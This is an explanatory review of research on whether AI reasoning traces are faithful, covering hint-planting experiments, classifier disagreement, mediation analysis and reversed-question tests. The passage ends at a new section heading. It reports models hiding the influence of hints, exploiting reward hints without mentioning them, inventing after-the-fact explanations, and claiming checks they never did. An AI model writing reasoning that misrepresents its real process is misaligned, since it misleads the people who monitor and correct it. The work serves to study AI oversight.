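# Measuring whether AI reasoning traces are faithful, and why formal traces are rarely reported

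## Reasoning traces and what makes one faithful

A reasoning trace is the record of intermediate steps that an AI system produces on the way to an answer. The steps can be sentences, symbols or calls to outside tools. The most familiar kind is the chain of thought, which a language model writes in ordinary language before it answers. People read traces partly to check the answer and partly to learn how the system reached it. Correct steps are enough for checking, but the trace shows how the system reached the answer only if it also matches the process behind it. Most papers call the degree of that match faithfulness. "Process fidelity" is an uncommon name for the same property.

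### What a model does when it writes out its reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It adds the token to the text and repeats. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the Transformer, in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves up the stack but not back down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result from an upper layer can therefore reach the lower layers again only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. The chain of thought thus serves as working memory for long calculations.

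*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in terms of search. Many problems need a procedure that chooses each step based on the previous one and stops when some condition is met, so the number of steps varies with the input. A single pass through a model's layers has a fixed depth, which limits how many such steps it can carry out. Writing out the steps removes this limit. In an idealised setting that Merrill and Sabharwal analysed, a Transformer that can write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

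This argument covers only problems too long for one pass. On shorter ones, the model can finish the calculation inside its layers and still write out steps, because training gave it that tendency. Even on long problems, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning goes through the text. Other relevant reasoning may stay in the layers, and the words may not have their usual meaning, although Korbak and colleagues think that by default they do.

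Training does not ensure that reasoning traces are faithful. Developers produce "reasoning models" largely by reinforcement learning, which in its purely outcome-based form rewards the model only for a correct final answer. A misleading trace that ends in the right answer therefore gets the same reward as an accurate one.

A trace can take forms other than prose. Some systems write and run a short program, or produce the steps of a mathematical proof. Software agents leave logs of their tool calls, such as searches, file edits and database queries. An evaluator can replay these logs to check whether the agent's account of its work matches what it did.

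### Validity, plausibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what the system relied on to reach its answer. Researchers often conflate it with three related properties.

A trace is valid when its steps are correct and lead to its conclusion, whether or not the system relied on them. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, use textbook logic to define validity precisely. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements and i is a statement inferred from them. A trace consists of a context C of starting statements and a sequence of steps. The trace is connected if every statement in every s either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s.

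Plausibility is how convincing a trace looks to a reader, and a plausible trace can be wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models judge security analyses that reasoning models had written. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. All three jurors accepted it, even though their input included the reference answer. Human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the claimed overflow cannot happen.

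Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the trace can detect or predict a given behaviour, such as cheating on a test. It depends on the observer as well as the text. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable only for a particular class of monitors, and only if such a monitor beats a simple baseline on held-out cases. A trace can pass that test and still omit a lot. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack", and a monitor can catch such a phrase whatever else the trace omits. A monitor's success also does not establish that the trace is faithful. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that a planted hint had changed from those it had not changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

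### One sum, four cases

Suppose a model is asked to add 36 and 59 and writes one of two short traces before answering 95. The first uses the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The second contains two mistakes that cancel: 30 + 50 = 70, 6 + 9 = 25, and 70 + 25 = 95. With either trace, the model could reach 95 by using the numbers it has written, or by some other route inside its layers that doesn't use the written steps.

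| Written steps | The model uses the written numbers | The model reaches 95 by another route |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; answer 95 | Valid and faithful | Valid but unfaithful |
| 30 + 50 = 70; 6 + 9 = 25; 70 + 25 = 95 | Invalid but faithful | Invalid and unfaithful |

Researchers have found close analogues of all four in real models. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of valid and faithful traces in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models small chained problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from the model's internal activations. The best probe recovered the value of A 17.9% of the time before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, and 97.4% of the time once the chain was under way. The intermediate value B could already be recovered about 50% of the time beforehand,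 so the model did some of the computation before writing, but it worked out the final answer as it wrote.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a valid but unfaithful explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model computed the sum internally. One path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. That explanation came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought in the strict sense, but Anthropic found the same kind of mismatch in steps written beforehand. Given a hard cosine to compute and a hint about the result, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

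In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed digits in the written additions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, and let it continue. On 252 + 175, the model carried the planted error through to its answer, 827. This trace is invalid but faithful, because the wrong step led to the wrong answer. On 148 + 753, the model's steps led to 601, but it then gave the correct total, 901. Those steps were also invalid, but the trace is unfaithful because the answer did not come from them.

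An invalid but faithful trace can be more useful to a developer than a valid but unfaithful one, because it shows where the calculation went wrong. All four traces in the table end in 95, so outcome-only evaluation, which scores only the final answer, gives them all full marks. Checking the steps distinguishes valid traces from invalid ones, but not faithful traces from unfaithful ones, because the two traces in each row are identical. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to do more, such as changing a number in the trace to see whether the answer changes.

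The same thing happens outside toy examples. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined stored traces from models on long counting tasks. It found 80 correct answers at lengths beyond what the models could count reliably, and the traces for 30 of them contained no actual count.

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A benchmark that scores final answers has high construct validity as a test of whether a model gets sums right, but much lower validity as a test of how it reasons.

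### Several definitions, and a matter of degree

The standard discussion of faithfulness predates chains of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about explanations of language-processing models in general, including heat-maps that mark which input words mattered most. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and they insist on distinguishing this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

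They found no consistent formal definition in the literature. What they found was a collection of tests that rested on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. (Arithmetic shows how strong this is: longhand addition and a large enough table of sums agree on every problem and share no steps.)
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
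- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Tests based on different definitions of faithfulness can give different results. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which faithfulness measures gave divergent results on the same data.

Definitions written for chains of thought differ as well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer only through the chain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation lets an observer learn the model's decision criteria. In a summary of that work, Mayne and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes the process accurately, from causal faithfulness, where the text also mattered to the answer. Suppose a model added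 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method inside its layers and then wrote that method out. The text would have explanatory faithfulness because it describes the method accurately, but it would fail the information-flow requirement because the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

Some definitions of faithfulness also include validity. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts breaks in a chain's logical continuity as a cause of unfaithfulness. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful only if its computations mirror logical validity. Under their definition, a trace that accurately shows a model's invalid reasoning cannot be called faithful.

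The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses faithfulness in a more distant sense, as the fraction of an answer's claims that the supplied context supports. This is a check for invented facts. The same entry also describes faithfulness as whether explanations reflect the true factors behind an output, which the fraction does not measure.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other main point is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the process and loses information, so on some inputs it will not match the process. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one, and we learn little from the many papers showing that some method is "not faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Treating faithfulness as a matter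 of degree is the sensible approach for chains of thought too, although it leaves open how to define the scale.

### No true process to read off

Nobody can measure faithfulness by directly comparing a trace with the model's real process. A model performs a very large number of arithmetic operations for each word, and those operations are not labelled in English. Human judgement cannot replace the comparison because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, there is no set of correct labels to train or test against.

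Interpretability tools show only part of a model's computation. Anthropic says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Modern chains of thought run to thousands of words. Outside researchers often cannot use these tools at all, because many developers of leading models do not share the weights or activations.

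Activations can be misleading even when researchers have access to them. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a trace contained particular steps of a security analysis, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers recorded the activations while the model had the trace in its input, so the probes may have detected only that the model was processing text containing those steps. That would not be evidence that the steps produced the answer. This objection applies less to the probes Kudo and colleagues used, which often recovered a value a few tokens before the model wrote it.

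English may also lack the vocabulary to describe a model's computation faithfully. Goodfire reports in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, somewhat like positions on a clock face. It is unclear how to describe this process in English with full faithfulness, or how much detail a description could omit and still be faithful. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, mostly from behaviour, and each kind of evidence requires its own assumptions about what a faithful trace would do.

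### Published traces and formal traces

Many systems now show users some reasoning, but this establishes only that a trace exists. The displayed text may not be what the model wrote. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation in the user interface. A summary can omit the hesitation and backtracking that readers need to judge the model's confidence. Nwadike and colleagues likewise distinguish results that only include a trace from results that test one.

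A formal trace is a reasoning trace written in a notation with fixed rules, so that a program can check each step. A verifier is the program or judge that decides whether a step is correct. Creswell and Shanahan's system partly meets this definition. Its language model selects premises from the context by sentence label ("sent 3"), so it cannot invent them and the trace stays connected. Whether each inference follows from its premises still depends on a second language model, and Creswell and Shanahan say they cannot guarantee that it does. In a proof language such as Lean, software checks the inferences too.

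Formality makes a trace's validity easy to check but doesn't make the trace more faithful. A model could arrive at 95 by the two parallel paths that Anthropic found, then write a valid Lean proof that 36 + 59 = 95 without describing those paths. A formal trace is more faithful when the system takes its answer from the trace itself, for instance by running the one-line program `print(36 + 59)` and returning the output. The answer then depends on the program by construction, though the program doesn't show why the model chose to write it. Jacovi and Goldberg would want even this built-in dependence tested, since they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified.

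## Experiments that plant a hint in the question

Nobody can list everything that influenced a model's answer, but a researcher can add one influence, usually a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write that most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on experiments of this kind, but they dispute what the experiments show.

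### How the experiment works

The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. Suppose it is a multiple-choice question and the model answers A.
2. Ask the question again with a hint to a different answer. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the items on which the model switched to the hinted answer. These are the influenced cases.
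4. Read the trace of each influenced case and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a single rate:

acknowledgement rate = (influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all influenced cases)

In an experiment with 500 questions, the hint might change 200 answers, and 50 of the traces for those answers might acknowledge it. The rate is then 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. Many papers call this the faithfulness rate, although it covers only one influence per question. The calculation excludes the other 300 questions because a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that had no effect.

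*CRoS* (2026) is a careful version of this experiment. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and only hints to wrong answers, so a wrong answer with the hint is probably due to the hint rather than the model's own mistakes. The questions are open-ended because a model guessing among four options would sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads each trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence on the answer.

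### The first results

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Some of its hints were much less direct than a professor's opinion. One version, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, but their explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. That figure measures how much the bias affected the answers, not how many traces left it out.

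Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) brought the design to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to questions from two standard multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The types were:

- sycophancy, where a person suggests an answer
- consistency, where the prompt attributes an earlier answer to the model
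- a visual pattern that marks one option
- metadata that contains an answer
- grader hacking, where the answer appears in material for grading the question
- unethical information, where the answer supposedly comes from unauthorised access

*Lie to Me* reports their main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates modestly and then stopped helping. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

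Reasoning models still mention hints more often than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training. The gap between 39% and 59% for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the rate depends on the details of the experiment.

### Separating the hint's effect from chance

The formula treats every switch as caused by the hint. But a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, and on a question it can't answer reliably, it may switch to the hinted option by chance. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the formula counts an omission even though there was no influence to report. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers and 60 of the traces acknowledge it, for a rate of 60%. If another 50 answers switch to the hinted option by chance and none of their traces mentions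 the hint, the rate falls to 60 ÷ 150, or 40%, although the traces still acknowledge the hint in 60 of the 100 cases where it changed the answer.

Some answers would match the hint even if the model hadn't seen it. To correct for this, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) takes the share of answers that follow a hint without mentioning it and subtracts the share that match when no hint is given. It also keeps only questions that the model can answer correctly without the hint. When its author dropped this restriction for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match an earlier experiment, the model followed the hint about twice as often. A good part of the apparent hint-following therefore came from questions that the model couldn't solve.

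The baseline changes the conclusion only for complex hints, which the model has to work out before it can use them. With simple hints, all eleven models in the study followed some hints silently beyond the baseline, though the effect varied about tenfold between models. With complex hints, little silent hint-following remained above the baseline, with the clear exception of Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points. The complex-hint result fits the argument that long calculations have to pass through the written text. It also means we can infer little from simple-hint rates about influences that take many steps to act on.

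*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) goes further and estimates a separate baseline for each question. For each of three small models, it selects 800 MMLU questions, spread evenly from those where the model never gives the target answer without the hint to those where it always does. It then samples the answers repeatedly, in some comparisons 200 times with the hint and 500 times without. Researchers can therefore measure how much a hint changes the frequency of an answer the model already sometimes gave, which a single pair of runs cannot show. The method needs hundreds of runs for each question, which is more practical with models of two or three billion parameters than with the largest ones.

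### Three classifiers on the same traces

Even with the right set of influenced cases, someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision matters. The data came from Young's companion study, *Lie to Me*, which put 498 MMLU and GPQA questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six types that Chen and colleagues used, which makes 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young ran three classifiers on all of them:

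- A text search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
- A two-stage pipeline began with the same search and passed the traces without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found an acknowledgement in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, as opposed to a passing mention. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

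With more than 10,000 cases, sampling error cannot explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and from 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet. The choice of classifier also changes which models look best:

| Model | Text search | Pipeline (rank) | Sonnet 4 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
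| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most open of these models on the pipeline's figures but falls in the bottom half on Sonnet's. The two rankings still agree in part, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). With only 12 models, the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

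The disagreement is largest for hints that involve social pressure. The pipeline found 97.3% of traces faithful for sycophancy hints, while Sonnet found 53.9%. For grader hints, the figures were 80.6% and 77.7%. In a typical sycophancy trace given by Young, the model notes that the professor suggested B, then writes that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The text search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental.

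Young considers both readings defensible. But these are all influenced cases, meaning the model answered differently without the professor's opinion. If the opinion caused the switch, a trace that presents it as a coincidence misdescribes how the model got to B, even if a reader can see the hint. Sonnet's stricter standard is therefore closer to measuring whether a trace accurately describes the model's process. The looser standard may be enough for a monitor that only has to notice the hint. Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with, so neither can be called correct in general.

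Sonnet is sometimes more lenient than the pipeline. For metadata hints, it classified 69.9% of traces as faithful, compared with the pipeline's 60.4%. Young describes one pattern in which the model writes that an answer fits "the expected format". Sonnet classifies this as an indirect reference to the metadata, but the text search finds no matching keyword.

#### Working out the agreement

Young measures the agreement between the two classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. These are the verdicts on the 2,034 sycophancy cases:

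| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, so the observed agreement is p_o = 1,149 ÷ 2,034 = 0.565. For the agreement expected by chance, suppose that each classifier gave out its verdicts at random but kept its overall rates. The pipeline calls 1,978 ÷ 2,034 = 0.972 of the cases faithful, and Sonnet 1,097 ÷ 2,034 = 0.539. They would then agree on "faithful" in 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 of cases and on "unfaithful" in 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013. Together this gives p_e = 0.537. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the classifiers achieve:

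κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) = (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By the usual convention, 0.06 counts as "slight" agreement. Kappa is 0.42 for the grader hints, which counts as "moderate", and 0.28 for all hints together.

The table shows that the pipeline is the more lenient classifier in all but two of the 885 disagreements, so Sonnet accepts almost exactly a subset of the traces that the pipeline accepts. The low kappa therefore does not mean that the two classifiers pick out faithful traces almost independently of each other. Given how often each one labels a trace faithful, the highest kappa they could reach is about 0.064, and they nearly reach it. They apply different thresholds, and more careful labelling with the same definitions would not make them agree.

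Published faithfulness rates for DeepSeek-R1 include 39% (Chen and colleagues), 59% (Chua and Evans), 74.8% (Young's Sonnet judge) and 94.8% (Young's pipeline). The experiments also used different prompts and model versions, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the whole spread. But such rates can't show whether one model is more faithful than another unless the same classifier produced both.

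The measured rate also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answer text. *Lie to Me* suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short summaries and leave out most of the thinking text. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

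### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

A low acknowledgement rate shows that traces leave out an influence. In 2025, Barez and colleagues went further and argued that a chain of thought alone does not explain a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava replied that December, and Barez and colleagues published a revised version in November 2026 that takes account of the reply.

In the revised version, a faithful explanation is a correct simplified account of the causes inside the model. It doesn't have to list every computation, but it has to meet four requirements:

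- Causal relevance: the steps matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the written reasoning and not from some other cause.
- Completeness: the chain discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the steps meet the normal standards of good reasoning.

A hint can make a reasoning trace fail the second and third requirements at once. Barez and colleagues describe a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last step and present it as its own sum. The reader sees what looks like an ordinary arithmetic error and cannot tell that it came from the prompt.

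Soundness is close to validity, which only some definitions of faithfulness include. Barez and colleagues made correct procedure part of faithfulness in their first version. In the revision, they say soundness is not strictly required but still list all four criteria as jointly necessary.

In addition to the evidence from hints, Barez and colleagues argue that a Transformer works along many paths at the same time, while a chain of thought is a single line of text. When a model computes the square root of 144, it may recall that 12 × 12 = 144, calculate the root and match the problem to similar ones, all in parallel. A written chain describes at most one of these routes. Much of the evidence for this comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, and they acknowledge that larger models may differ. They still expect the mismatch to persist, because larger models share the same basic architecture.

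Barez and colleagues worry about the practical use of such chains of thought. A self-driving system might detect a cyclist but misclassify them as a static sign, while its chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trusted the chain would look for a fault in detection instead of classification. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought make claims that depend on the chain reflecting the model's real computation.

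One objection is that people also invent reasons after the fact, yet nobody dismisses human explanations altogether. Barez and colleagues answer that in critical work we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often use chains of thought without checking them this way. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, so it is realistic to aim for a closer match between what the model writes and what it computes.

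#### A hint can act through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the standard result. They gave three small models questions from three reasoning datasets, each with one of three hints: the Stanford professor, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. At least 80% of the influenced traces didn't mention the hint, rising to nearly all for the metadata and the black squares. But when they applied tests that remove or unlearn the reasoning steps, including one by Lanham and colleagues, many of the same traces counted as faithful, and for some models more than half did.

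They explain this by separating unfaithfulness from incompleteness. An incomplete trace can describe real steps without naming what prompted them. To test whether the steps were real, they used causal mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace.

Write x for the plain question and x_h for the question with the hint. Write c and c_h for the traces that the model produces for each, and p(question, trace) for the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

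direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, researchers add the hint but keep the original trace. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out and substitute the trace that the model wrote with the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 with the original question and trace, 0.30 with the hint and the original trace, and 0.45 with the original question and the new trace. The direct effect is the increase from 0.10 to 0.30, or 0.20, and the indirect effect is the increase from 0.10 to 0.45, or 0.35, so in this example the hint works mostly through the written reasoning.

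Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model on every dataset. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the three datasets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was significantly larger on two for gemma-3-4b. Metadata hints mostly acted directly, and black squares mostly acted through the trace. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the traces instead lowered the probability of the hinted answer under metadata hints.

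A positive indirect effect means that at least part of the hint's influence passes through the written steps. This rules out the reading of the hint experiments in which the model settles on the hinted answer and the trace plays no part in producing it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the hint as nudging the reasoning without appearing in it, and argues that such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but would not be enough for complex scheming.

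Zaman and Srivastava have not shown, however, that these traces are good explanations. A reader learns which steps led to C, but not that the model would have argued for A without the professor's opinion. By Barez and colleagues' requirements, the trace is causally relevant but incomplete, because it omits a critical cause. Whether to call that unfaithful depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer needs the mediation result. An auditor who wants to know whether a trace would reveal a bias needs the acknowledgement rate, and the omission counts against the trace no matter how the bias influenced the answer.

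A trace can also mention a hint that did not drive the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests for this with arithmetic problems. In training, 75% of the hints are correct, so a model can score about 75% by copying them. The paper then alters the hint to see whether the answer changes.

#### More attempts and the faithful@k measure

If traces leave hints out only because they are selective, some of the model's other attempts at the same question should mention them. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k traces acknowledges the hint. They sample 128 traces for each question and keep the n traces that end in the hinted answer. If c of these acknowledge the hint, then:

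faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen traces omit the hint. The published measure averages this chance over questions.

With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, more attempts made little difference for any of the three small models. For Qwen-3-32B, the measure rose under all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incomplete reporting.

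The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because faithful@k goes up with k whenever a model mentions the hint even occasionally. A model that acknowledges the hint in one out of eight independent runs scores 0.125 at k = 1 and 1 − (7/8)^16, or about 0.88, at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the measure could be picking out lucky runs, but reply that the metadata and black-square curves should then rise in a similar way. But a model that mentions a hint in one run out of 200 would score only about 0.08 at k = 16, which looks almost flat on a graph. Different base rates could therefore produce both patterns. Faithful@k does establish that these models can mention the professor, but a user who reads one trace usually won't see the mention.

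Their classifier, a judge model, is another weakness. It matched their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite this because acknowledgements are rare, so a judge can be right most of the time by answering no. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that remove or unlearn steps, using only traces without hint words, the conclusions held.

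The two sides disagree less about the experiment than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava accept that it measures whether a model reports a known influence, and they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a high reporting rate would not show that the remaining steps are causal or that the trace names every important factor, but they still hold that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

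*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a perfect score can imply little. The method puts a wrapper around the model that checks whether the trace credits the hint. If it doesn't, the wrapper removes the hint and asks again. A deterministic model then returns the answer it gave without the hint, so the item no longer counts as an influenced case. If the check makes no mistakes, the trace credits the hint in every remaining influenced case, and the rate is exactly 1. The wrapper is useful because it removes an influence that the trace didn't disclose, but it doesn't change the traces the model writes on questions without a hint.

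### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Results from one kind of hint don't carry over easily to another. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Faithfulness is even harder to measure on ordinary questions, because nobody has planted an influence, so there is no known cause to look for in the trace.

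In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. If a model answers no to "Is X larger than Y?" and no to "Is Y larger than X?", the two traces cannot both reflect one stable way of reaching an answer. The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and similar subjects, after removing pairs where the same answer to both questions could be correct.

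One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat. The reasoning in the published example relied on the two places being in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. One of those traces included the argument that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

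A single contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% from an even split. The correct answer to the version with lower accuracy had to go against that lean. These conditions select pairs on which a general preference for yes or no probably overrode the facts, and the traces never mentioned such a preference.

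In the version published in 2026, the rates range from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. DeepSeek-R1's rate is 0.37%. Earlier versions reported 3.2% to 19.6%, and the rates fell as the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is far too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, but it exceeds the rates of the best models, so their few remaining cases are uncertain.

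The 0.04% is not comparable with the 25% acknowledgement rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two figures don't show that the model is faithful when no hint is planted. The 25% is a share of only those cases where a hint is known to have changed the answer, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, including the great majority on which the model may simply have known the facts. The reversed questions also detect only one type of hidden influence, and only when it is strong enough to produce contradictory answers.

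Arcuschin and colleagues also consider whether the order of the names might cause the contradictions by changing which facts a model recalls. The model could then be reasoning faithfully from different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited different facts in the two versions without changing its line of argument. But in a median of 18% of the pairs for each model, it used the same facts and argued differently, which recall cannot explain. Probes could also partly predict the model's lean before it began to reason. Arcuschin and colleagues still describe their measure as behavioural. Consistent answers are necessary for a faithful trace but not sufficient.

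They also looked for hidden shortcuts in correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2 and found that it failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. The trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

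## Experiments that change the reasoning steps

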